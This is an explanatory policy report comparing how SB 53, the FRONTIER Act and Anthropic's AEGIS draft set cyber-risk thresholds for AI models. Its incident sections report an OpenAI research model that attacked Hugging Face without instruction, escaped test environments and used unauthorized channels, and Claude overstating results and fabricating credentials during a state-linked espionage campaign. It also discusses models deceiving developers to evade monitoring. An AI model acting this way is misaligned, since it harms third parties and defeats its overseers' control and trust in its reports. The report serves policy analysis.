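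For Medicare patients already in hospital when an attack began, the chance of dying there rose from about 3 in 100 to about 4 in 100. The researchers estimated that ransomware killed between 42 and 67 Medicare patients from 2016 to 2021. They did not count younger patients, people who died after leaving hospital or patients at neighbouring hospitals that took in the overflow, so the full number could be higher. But the estimate is based on a fairly small number of deaths and on the assumption that, without the attacks, death rates at the attacked hospitals would have changed in the same way as at other hospitals.

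That range covers all the attacks over six years, but its lower end is below SB 53's threshold for one incident. At one extra death per 100 patients, an attack would have to hit hospitals with more than 5,000 inpatients to cause more than 50 extra deaths. In February 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine, ransomware forced the University of Mississippi Medical Center, which has seven hospitals, to work without its IT systems for nine days. If those hospitals had 1,000 inpatients when the attack began, the study's rate would imply about ten extra deaths. This may be an overestimate, because the rate comes from older patients.

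An attack on a supplier that many hospitals share could affect 5,000 inpatients at once, so it could reach the casualty threshold. But the number of patients affected doesn't by itself determine the number of casualties. WannaCry disrupted many English hospitals on the same day, and in a 2019 study Ghafur and colleagues found no increase in deaths at the infected ones, although they called mortality a crude measure of harm. The harm depends largely on how long systems stay down and whether staff can treat patients without them.

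SB 53 also counts serious injuries, which may be more common than deaths. A stroke patient treated an hour late, for example, may survive with a permanent disability. Whether an attack meets the law's threshold could depend on these injuries, but they are harder to study than deaths because hospital claims don't record every disability.

Under the single-incident rule, deaths at separate hospitals would probably not be counted together. If criminals used one model against 60 hospitals over two years and each attack led to one extra death, a statistical study might detect the 60 deaths without identifying any patient who died because of an attack. Showing that the model materially contributed to each death would be even harder.

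### Do more capable attackers do more damage?

The six cases in the table are too few to show that damage rises with attacker tier. The three largest losses came from state-linked attackers, but so did the smallest, the Bybit theft. With four state-linked attacks and two criminal ones, the three largest losses would all come from state-linked attacks one time in five even if losses had nothing to do with attacker tier.

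Such a table is also a poor basis for comparing state and criminal attacks because it selects attacks that became famous for being expensive. It leaves out state operations that cost the victim little, including most quiet espionage, and the many small criminal attacks. To learn whether state teams do more damage on average, researchers would need records of ordinary attacks by both groups, including failed ones. The table does show that criminals without a state's resources can cause losses above $1 billion.

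Much of the damage seems to have depended on the victim's position in the economy. Change Healthcare handled payments for a large part of the American health system, so one intrusion disrupted thousands of organizations. UnitedHealth's chief executive told Congress that the attackers had used stolen login details on a remote-access system that didn't require a second proof of identity. In the loss formula, a basic security gap made the chance of success high and Change's role in payments made the loss per success high, and neither required an exceptional attacker.

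A company threshold based on whether a model can find new zero-days would not have covered this kind of attack. A threshold based on whether a model helps someone of low or medium skill carry out a highly disruptive attack, such as Microsoft's High level, would fit better. In the Binance theft, according to Infosecurity Magazine, the thieves spent months deceiving the exchange's engineers and used malware that relied on a zero-day. A threshold for expert teams would be more relevant to that attack.

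NotPetya and WannaCry spread automatically, so the damage went far beyond any victims the attackers had chosen. The attackers' skill may have made the malware effective, but it did not let them control the result. A less careful group that obtained similar malware could do as much harm, which is a problem for any threshold that treats the most skilled attackers as the most dangerous.

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) provides better evidence about how skill relates to the use of AI. It covers 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, and scores each on the threat the user posed, how much the model contributed and the actual or potential impact. The correlation between technical skill and the rest of the score was only 0.28, so skill accounted for about 8% of the variation in the rest of the score.

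The score measures how concerning Anthropic found each case, not how much money anyone lost. Guru and colleagues also chose accounts they had enough detail on, so the most careful attackers may be missing. Still, the weak correlation is evidence against looking at only one attacker tier. Meserole (2026) told a US House subcommittee in *The AI Security Landscape* that AI had helped state-linked groups at every stage of an attack and let fairly unsophisticated criminals make a profit. He expects the effect to be greatest on small, poorly defended operators in sectors such as water and health care, which skilled attackers may not have thought worth the effort.

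### The espionage campaign of 2025

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation the company detected in September 2025 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The attackers used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, against about 30 organizations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. The attackers stole data, but the report contains no estimate of the loss.

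Anthropic estimates that the model did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and approved the important steps, such as moving from searching for weaknesses to exploiting them. In one example, the model spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results. These figures come from the company whose model the attackers used, and outsiders can't easily check them.

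This campaign would be hard to judge against a harm-magnitude threshold, either before or after it happened. No deaths were reported, and a victim of espionage usually still has the data the spies copied. A court might treat the lost secrecy of a chemical formula, for example, as damage to intangible property, but someone would have to estimate the value of that loss. The human approvals might in any case put the campaign outside SB 53's clause on attacks without meaningful human oversight.

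A capability threshold could have given some warning, depending on the company. Anthropic had no formal cyber threshold at the time. Under a threshold like OpenAI's High, evaluators might have flagged a model that could do most of an attack by itself, but only if they had tested it with suitable software. According to Guru and colleagues, the campaign used a similar number of techniques to many medium-risk users. It stood out because the attackers had built software to make the model carry out one stage after another.

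The campaign also poses a problem for definitions that require *full* automation. Anthropic found that Claude often overstated its results and sometimes made up data, such as claiming to have login details that didn't work, so people had to check its findings. A model that needs a few minutes of supervision is not fully autonomous, but that hardly matters to a state team with plenty of staff.

An actor-capability threshold for novices would not have covered these attackers, who were well resourced and professionally coordinated. One for experts might have, but this is uncertain because the attackers relied mostly on ordinary security tools that anyone can obtain. The model seems to have given them speed and scale more than a new kind of attack. Microsoft's Critical level, for example, concerns *new* strategies against hardened targets, so it might not have applied. Anthropic infers that less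 experienced groups may now be able to mount similar attacks, which is plausible, but this case doesn't demonstrate it.

### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the July 2026 attack mainly to a research model available only to the company's own staff. The model was similar in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had rated High. The models involved ran with reduced safeguards, communicated through channels OpenAI had not authorized, and compromised parts of OpenAI's own research systems.

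People set up the test, but nobody told the models to attack Hugging Face. Fortune (2026) quotes a Hugging Face employee's view that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". There are no known injuries, and neither company appears to have published a loss figure.

| | Espionage campaign, 2025 | Attack on Hugging Face, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Known damage | Stolen data from a handful of organizations; no loss figure | Intrusions at OpenAI, Hugging Face and other third parties; no loss figure |
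| Human direction | People chose targets and approved key steps | People set the test but did not direct the attack |
| Harm-magnitude threshold, before | Probably no warning | Probably no warning |
| Harm-magnitude threshold, after | Known damage far below it | Known damage far below it |
| Capability threshold, before | Possible warning, but Anthropic had no formal cyber threshold | Probable warning at OpenAI's High level |
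| Capability threshold, after | Strong evidence of automation, short of a full attack without people | Strong evidence of an attack without human direction |
| Actor-capability threshold, before | No warning from a novice threshold; possible warning from an expert one | Little warning, since the danger did not come from an outside attacker |
| Actor-capability threshold, after | Evidence of uplift for a state team | No attacker to place in a tier |

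The harm framing does worst on this incident if it counts only the damage that occurred. Many organizations download models and data from Hugging Face, so an intruder who wanted to spread malicious code might have done far more damage with similar access. SB 53 leaves room for this argument because it defines a *risk* of harm. A regulator could treat the incident as a near miss, but it would then have to estimate how likely a much worse outcome had been, with all the difficulties of making such an estimate before release.

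A High rating might have identified the ability but would not have been enough to prevent the attack. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that the behaviour behind the breach had appeared in OpenAI's research environment more than two months earlier. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the company missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were exploiting flaws and leaving their test environments. Those signs concerned the models' tendencies, which a capability threshold does not measure.

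Most company thresholds also assume that the danger comes from someone misusing a released model. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* argues that the safeguards on the company's public products would have recognized the attack as unsafe. If so, the same model might have been safer in public use than inside the company, and a check done only before release would have come too late.

Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI asked two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, to look only at events between 7 and 13 July. Their analysis is valuable evidence about how the agents worked together, but it is less useful for judging how well OpenAI handled the signs that appeared before 7 July.

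### More attacks or larger ones?

The two AI cases did little measurable damage, but AI may be adding to losses through many ordinary attacks. *Overwhelmed cyber firms turn away hack victims as AI-powered attacks surge*, in The Business Times, describes a Reuters survey of 16 cyberattack response, technology and insurance companies. Most reported sharp increases in breaches in October 2026, and many put the rise between 30% and 100%. Experts in the article blame freely available tools that let models carry out long operations with almost no human help.

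Other counts are less dramatic. *Timeline of major 2026 cyberattacks as threats surge* (Stevenson, 2026) reports that the number of organizations named on criminals' leak sites rose by about 40% in the first nine months of the year. Yet a privacy group counted about 10% fewer data breaches in the first half of 2026 than a year earlier. Both counts are incomplete, because leak sites mostly list victims who refused to pay and only 21 American states publish the breach reports they receive. The October surge came after both periods, so the figures don't necessarily conflict. None of them shows how many attacks needed AI.

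Help Net Security reports that, in the survey of breach costs, more than a quarter of organizations hit by a malicious attack said AI had driven it, and that these attacks cost about $1 million more on average. AI may not be the reason for the higher cost, however, because victims may not know what tools an attacker used, and attackers with AI may choose richer targets.

If AI enabled 1,000 extra breaches a year at the average cost of $4.99 million, the damage would total about $5 billion. SB 53 would probably exclude this damage because its rule applies to single incidents. A threshold based on how much AI helps novices or automates attacks fits this pattern better because it covers an ability that can be used in many attacks.

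The Binance theft happened during the same October surge and is the only 2026 attack in the table with a loss above $1 billion. The public accounts do not show whether the thieves used AI. According to IBTimes UK's *Who Is TraderTraitor?*, Binance has promised a fuller technical report once its investigation ends.

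## Which legal duties can rest on each framing?

A legal duty works only if the people applying it have enough evidence at the time. Before release, most evidence comes from tests, which suit capability thresholds. Harm-magnitude thresholds are better suited to duties that apply after an attack, when investigators can count losses. Suspension is the hardest case, because a regulator has to act before the harm happens but may have to show how large it would be.

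| Duty | When someone has to decide | Evidence at that point | Framing it can support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | Before or during development | Attack scenarios, results from older models | Harm to choose the risks, capability to set the thresholds |
| Testing | Before release | Test results | Capability; actor-capability if there are trials with people |
| Reporting | After a test or an incident | Test results, or the first facts about an incident | Capability for test results; harm for disasters |
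| Auditing | At regular intervals | Company records and test results | Mostly capability |
| Suspension | Before the harm, perhaps within days | Test results, state of the safeguards, signs of misuse | Capability, with harm as the reason for acting |
| Liability | After the harm | Losses, injuries, records of what the model did | Harm |

### Planning

SB 53 uses both framings in its planning duty. The law sets the size of the harm, and each large frontier developer (one with annual revenue above $500 million) decides which capabilities could lead to it. According to the enacted text in AGORA, the developer must publish a framework describing how it approaches "defining and assessing thresholds" for judging "whether a frontier model has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk".

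This works fairly well for planning because the company needs only a rough idea of the harm. It might reason that an unsupervised attack on a bank could steal more than $1 billion, and that a model would have to break into well-defended networks without help to carry it out. It could then set its threshold somewhat below that ability. It doesn't need to know whether the yearly chance of the theft is 1% or 3%.

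The duty comes from amendments that the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection set out for its hearing on 16 July 2025. The bill had previously required companies to describe their tests and safeguards, but not the results that would make them act. The committee noted that Google had reported its Gemini 2.5 Pro model had reached an early warning level for cyberattacks, and that OpenAI had given a similar warning about biology. It thought such thresholds showed how companies judge risk, and that outside experts could check a company's reports by testing its models against the same thresholds.

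The July text was stricter than the law that passed. It would have required a company to specify what it would do when a model reached each threshold, and to tell the Attorney General the first time a model reached one. The enacted law requires the framework to cover how the company applies safeguards based on its assessments, but it doesn't require a specific response at each threshold or a report when a model first reaches one.

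Anthropic uses its Frontier Compliance Framework to meet SB 53's requirements. When it announced the framework in December 2025, the company described a tiered system for assessing what its models can do in several areas, including cyber offence. Anthropic's better-known Responsible Scaling Policy is a separate document and no longer has a cyber threshold, so someone who read only that policy could wrongly conclude that the company had no cyber tiers.

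### Who should set the thresholds?

The main advantage of letting companies set thresholds is that companies can update them quickly. Legislators would have to pass a new law to change SB 53's $1 billion figure, but a company can revise a capability threshold as soon as it learns that a test has become too easy or that attackers have found a new use for a model. If the revision is material, the company must publish the new framework and its reasons for the change within 30 days.

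The disadvantage is that the company can also make a threshold higher or vaguer. The committee's analysis quotes an earlier Google threshold, which applied to a model that cut the cost or resources of high-impact cyberattacks by "an order of magnitude or more", meaning to a tenth or less. Google DeepMind's January 2026 threshold has no such number. Google may have had good reasons for dropping it, but it was the only figure outsiders could have tried to check. SB 53 would now require the company to explain such a change, but would not prevent it.

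The law's penalties may also encourage vague promises. A large developer that breaks its own framework can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. A company that promises to stop a release if novices succeed in 20% of attempts on a practice network takes a greater legal risk than one that promises to stop if the help is "significant". But for a company with the minimum revenue of $500 million, $1 million is only 0.2% of a year's revenue, so public criticism may do more than the fine to make the company keep its promises.

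The FRONTIER Act would give companies less control. The US House text would have a federal official set minimum requirements for frameworks within 180 days of the bill becoming law and review them at least once a year. The official could, for example, require every company to state in advance which test results would meet its threshold. Companies could still update their thresholds, but they couldn't drop such a requirement on their own. The official would need enough technical staff to judge whether a company's threshold was reasonable, because the company would usually know more about the model.

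### Testing

SB 53 requires companies to carry out the assessments they have promised in their frameworks and to publish summaries of the results by the time of release, but it does not prescribe any tests. A capability threshold suits this duty because the company can compare it with what it has observed. An actor-capability threshold suits it only if the company has tested people using the model or has a convincing way to infer how much the model would help them.

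The law also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. The state could enforce this rule much more easily for statements about capability than for statements about the size of harm. If a company says that its model "did not complete an attack on the test network", the Attorney General could check that against the company's records. If the company instead says that the model "poses no material risk of a $1 billion attack", the Attorney General would have to show that the estimate was unreasonable, and competent experts may disagree about it by a factor of ten.

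### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

Public enforcement of SB 53 is hard to find, but Fortune reported in February 2026 that the Midas Project, a non-profit watchdog, had accused OpenAI of breaking the law over its release of GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI was treating as High for cyber risk.

The dispute was about what OpenAI had to do once a model counted as High. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI's framework required safeguards against such a model misbehaving, for instance by deceiving its developers, and that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without them. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant to require these safeguards only for models that also had long-range autonomy, the ability to pursue a goal over a long period without help. It said its tests had not shown this ability in GPT-5.3-Codex and that it was confident it had complied with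 SB 53.

No public action by the Attorney General seems to have followed, so the allegation remains unproven. It still shows what a case under SB 53 might look like. Neither side had to estimate how much damage the model could do, because the company had already accepted that it should be treated as High. A court would mainly have had to interpret OpenAI's document and decide whether the company had followed it.

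That is much easier than estimating the chance of a $1 billion attack. But the company wrote the document, and it benefits if a court accepts that the wording was unclear. A judge might be reluctant to reward the company for its own poor drafting, and equally reluctant to penalize it for breaking a rule whose meaning nobody could determine.

### Which incidents do companies have to report?

A developer must report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. SB 53 recognizes four kinds of incident, and two of them count only if someone dies or is injured:

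| Event | July 2025 committee text | SB 53, enacted | FRONTIER Act, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone steals, alters or gains unauthorized access to a model's weights | Always | Only if it results in death or bodily injury | Always |
| A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The developer loses control of a model | If it causes death, injury or property damage | Only if it causes death or bodily injury | Always |
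| A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test meant to provoke this | Always | Only if it shows materially increased catastrophic risk | Only if it shows materially increased catastrophic risk |
| A model reaches one of the company's own danger thresholds for the first time | Yes | No | No |
| Usual deadline | 15 days | 15 days | 72 hours |

A model's weights are the numbers that determine how it responds, and anyone who copies them can run the model without the developer's safeguards. If a criminal group stole the weights of a model that was very good at hacking, SB 53 would not require a report of the theft itself until someone was injured. By then the group might have been using the model for months. Even if the group used the model to steal $300 million, that loss would not trigger the requirement unless someone was also injured.

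The injury requirement fits cyber risk particularly badly, because most cyberattacks cause financial loss and disruption rather than injury. The break-in at Hugging Face caused no known injuries, so OpenAI would have had to report it under SB 53 only if it met the deception test. That test depends on whether the models deceived OpenAI itself and whether their behaviour showed a materially higher catastrophic risk.

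Only the deception category can require a report before any harm happens. It depends partly on what the model did, but the developer must also decide whether the deception shows an increased risk of a disaster above the law's harm thresholds. Deception would probably qualify if the model hid attempts to copy itself to another company's computers, but might not if it hid a few failed tests.

A developer may not know within 15 days whether an attack has caused more than $1 billion of property damage. Victims often take months to add up their losses, and may not tell the developer. The law's 15 days begin when the developer discovers the incident, so it can arguably wait until it knows the total. The FRONTIER Act is stricter, because its 72 hours begin when the developer has enough facts for a "reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred.

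A duty to report when a model first crosses a threshold would have avoided this problem, because developers know their own test results. The reports would have warned the state about a dangerous model before anyone used it in an attack. But a company could have delayed reporting by setting its threshold high, and the state might have received many reports about models that never caused harm. Companies' public summaries of their assessments now provide some of the same information, but only for models they release. For models used internally, large developers must send summaries of any catastrophic risk assessments to the Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months.

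### Auditing

An auditor can check whether a company followed its framework without judging whether the framework was any good. For example, a company might promise to test a model on a practice network and restrict access if the model passes. An auditor could then check whether the model passed and whether the company restricted access. The auditor needs test records and a clear threshold, but no estimate of future damage.

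The July 2025 amendments would have required annual audits of this kind, but the enacted law requires no audits. The audits would have started in 2030, to give the auditing industry time to grow. Auditors would also have had to identify any part of a company's framework that was too unclear for them to tell whether the company had complied. They might have caught the ambiguity in OpenAI's framework before it became the subject of a complaint.

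The FRONTIER Act would require large developers to undergo an annual audit of whether they had followed their frameworks. Very large developers, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would also have to hire a licensed "independent verification organization". The organization would report at least every six months on whether the framework and safeguards were adequate, meaning that the model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk.

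Two evaluators could agree on every test result and still disagree about whether the benefits were worth the risk. The bill partly addresses this by requiring evaluators to submit their benchmarks and methods for approval before they get a licence. Approved methods would at least make their reports easier to compare.

An evaluator could lose its licence if models it had approved turned out to be inadequately protected, unless it had identified the problem and the company had failed to fix it. But the bill would protect licensed evaluators from lawsuits over catastrophic losses, except when their wilful misconduct caused death or serious physical injury. A bank that lost $2 billion could not use this exception to sue the evaluator, even if the misconduct was deliberate.

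### Who could stop a model?

SB 53 has no procedure for suspending a model. The FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's AEGIS draft both do, and they use the same figures of 50 people and $1 billion. They differ mainly in who can order a suspension and how soon a judge gets involved. CNA and Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI* relay details of the AEGIS draft from a Politico report of October 2026.

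| | FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | AEGIS draft, as reported |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | "Imminent catastrophic risk" | "Imminent enumerated risk" |
| Evaluator's duty | Refer the danger to the commerce secretary within 72 hours of identifying it | Report it to the Commerce Department within 72 hours of completing the assessment |
| Who orders a suspension | The commerce secretary | A federal judge in Washington, at the department's request |
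| When a court is involved | Normally after a final order | Before any suspension |
| Length | Up to 45 days at first, then up to 90 days at a time | Not reported |

The FRONTIER Act defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk". Read literally, this definition is easy to meet, because a risk can be present today even if the attack is years away. Model B, the invented model that helps expert teams, would pose a present risk as soon as attackers could use it. A developer could object that this reading makes "imminent" pointless, since almost every catastrophic risk worth regulating is already present. The developer would want the secretary to show that an attack was likely soon.

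The secretary could issue a provisional order based on a preliminary determination, without waiting for a technical assessment. The developer would normally get a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger was too urgent. The developer could then ask for a hearing within ten days, and the secretary would have to decide within another 30. At the hearing, the secretary would have to show that "adequate evidence" supported the order.

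A final order would need a written finding with reasons and would last up to 90 days, but the secretary could renew it after making a new finding. A model could therefore be off the market for about 135 days before the first renewal. Except for constitutional challenges, courts could not review the case until the final order, and they could then overturn that order only on limited grounds, such as arbitrariness.

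These rules partly compensate for the difficulty of predicting a $1 billion attack. The secretary can act on weak evidence, but only for a short time, and needs better evidence to continue. The secretary could also issue a narrow order that suspends only the features that let the public use a model for hacking, or that allows the company to release the model with specified safeguards. An order would normally cover modified versions and new models trained largely on the suspended model's outputs, so the company couldn't avoid it by training a smaller copy.

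Under the AEGIS draft, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a judge before it could act. A judge is less likely than a cabinet member to act for political reasons, but may not be able to assess a model quickly. Suppose an evaluator finds that a newly released model can break into power companies' networks without help. The evaluator could report this within three days, but the department would still have to show the judge that the model created an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, and the test results alone would not be enough to prove that.

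A threshold based only on capability would be easier to prove, but it would sometimes stop models that were safe enough. The same ability to find flaws helps companies repair their own software, and good safeguards can keep most attackers from using it. OpenAI, for example, released Astra with restrictions after rating it Critical. A more workable rule might require suspension when a model has a specified capability and lacks adequate safeguards, since an evaluator can examine both at the time.

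### The dispute over Anthropic's draft

The AEGIS draft drew criticism soon after Politico described it on 16 October 2026. Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) objects that the government could not act against a model that seemed likely to kill or seriously injure only a few people, or to cause less than $1 billion of damage. This slightly overstates the gap, because the draft would also require companies to test their models, publish safety plans and report serious incidents. But the objection is right about suspension, because the draft would bar other federal agencies from stopping a model, leaving no obvious federal alternative below the threshold.

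Business Today reports that the AEGIS draft mirrors language in California laws, including SB 53, and Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), a law firm's note, also traces the wording to California. That precedent doesn't show that the figures suit the draft, which would use them for a different purpose. Under SB 53, they determine which dangers a company must plan for, and a company loses little by planning for an unlikely attack. Under the AEGIS draft, they would determine when a court can stop a product, so the government would have to prove what California only requires companies to consider.

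Baker Botts also notes that no incident disclosed by the leading AI companies had caused more than $1 billion in damage or widespread deaths. This would not rule out a suspension, because the draft concerns future risk, but a judge might be reluctant to find that a model posed an imminent risk of a kind of disaster that had never happened.

Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, was more positive. CNA quotes him as calling Anthropic's draft "pretty reasonable" but "weaker" than the FRONTIER Act. In longer comments quoted in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, a post by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, he described the draft as significantly weaker in its emergency shutdown powers and in rulemaking, the power of officials to set detailed requirements. He called the draft's rulemaking "almost nonexistent". Weaker rulemaking would also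 leave companies more freedom to set their own capability thresholds.

Bullock also said that someone who cared about safety might prefer weaker powers, because a president who disliked a particular AI company could abuse stronger ones. Anthropic has some reason to worry about this. According to CNA, the US government forced it to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June 2026. Whether or not that suspension was justified, it shows that the government can already put heavy pressure on a company. Bullock thought the draft improved on the FRONTIER Act in some ways, such as giving auditors better access to information.

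Mowshowitz was much more critical. He said the draft would override more state law than the FRONTIER Act, with weaker enforcement, and he doubted it would make people safer than having no new federal law. He also thought a company founded to promote safety should have asked for more than a compromise bill introduced months earlier. He mainly objected to what the public would give up in return for the federal rules, so lowering the $1 billion threshold would not be enough to answer his criticism.

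Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* reproduces a reply from Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government. Cimino said Anthropic had shared the draft with a few congressional offices that wanted to see its ideas as a bill, and that the draft did not include everything the company wanted. He accepted that parts of it could be better, and said Anthropic would make clearer that states should keep an important role in areas such as standards for evaluators.

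On suspension, Cimino said Anthropic wanted the Commerce Department to be able to ask a court to block a model with "dangerous capabilities and insufficient safeguards", supported by an independent evaluator's assessment. This is closer to a capability threshold than to the harm threshold in the reported text. Under Cimino's wording, a judge could decide largely from tests of the model and its safeguards, whereas under the reported wording the judge would also have to predict a disaster. This difference could decide many cases, so it would be worth settling the wording before the bill reached Congress.

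### Liability and terrorism insurance

By the time a victim sues, the harm has happened and a court can hear evidence about its size and cause. The court doesn't need a $1 billion minimum. SB 53 leaves other legal rights in place, so a hospital that lost $2 million in an attack could still sue a developer for negligence. The hospital would have to show, among other things, that the developer's carelessness contributed to the loss.

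A capability threshold could help the hospital prove its case. If the developer had reported that its model could break into similar networks without help, the developer would find it harder to argue that such an attack was unforeseeable. This could also make companies more reluctant to publish detailed results.

SB 1047 would have based some of its largest penalties on actual harm. According to the Assembly committee, a developer whose model caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent risk to public safety, could have paid up to 10% of the cost of the computing used to train it, and up to 30% for a repeat offence. For a model with $100 million in computing costs, those limits would have been $10 million and $30 million. The July 2025 version of SB 53 would have reserved its largest penalties, up to $10 million for repeat offences, for companies that knowingly created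 a material risk of death, serious injury or catastrophe. SB 53 as enacted caps penalties at $1 million per violation, with the amount depending on severity.

The US terrorism insurance programme, which Congress created to share insurers' losses from major terrorist attacks, shows how a dollar threshold can work after an event. Hermann's *The TRIA Challenge Revisited* explains that insured property and casualty losses must reach $5 million before the government can certify an event as an act of terrorism. If losses reach at least $200 million, the government covers 80% of insurers' losses above a deductible.

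Insurers can apply these figures by adding up claims after an attack, so nobody has to estimate beforehand whether a particular bomb or computer program will exceed the threshold. If an attack caused $150 million in insured losses, the government could certify it but would not pay. At $250 million, payments could begin. Congress can revise the amounts when it renews the programme. A bill introduced in 2026 would raise the $5 million minimum to $10 million in 2029.

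Even then, a decision could take up to four months, because the same bill would give the Treasury 30 days after an event to announce that it was considering certification and another 90 days to decide. SB 53's 15-day deadline for reporting an incident looks short by comparison, especially if the report depends on whether losses have passed $1 billion.

Cyberattacks are a difficult case for the programme, mainly for reasons other than the amount of money involved. Hermann cites a 2025 report by the Government Accountability Office, which reviews federal programmes for Congress. The office warned that many cyberattacks might not count as violent or dangerous acts, might not clearly be attempts to coerce the population or influence the government, and might not meet the rules on where the damage occurs. It suggested that any federal insurance for cyberterrorism might need to be a separate programme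 with clearer criteria.

The Treasury appears never to have certified an attack, so the programme is better evidence about how to design a dollar threshold than about how one works in practice. SB 53 could face a similar problem after a cyberattack. Even if accountants established that an attack had destroyed $1.4 billion of property, a court would still have to decide whether a human had meaningfully supervised the model.
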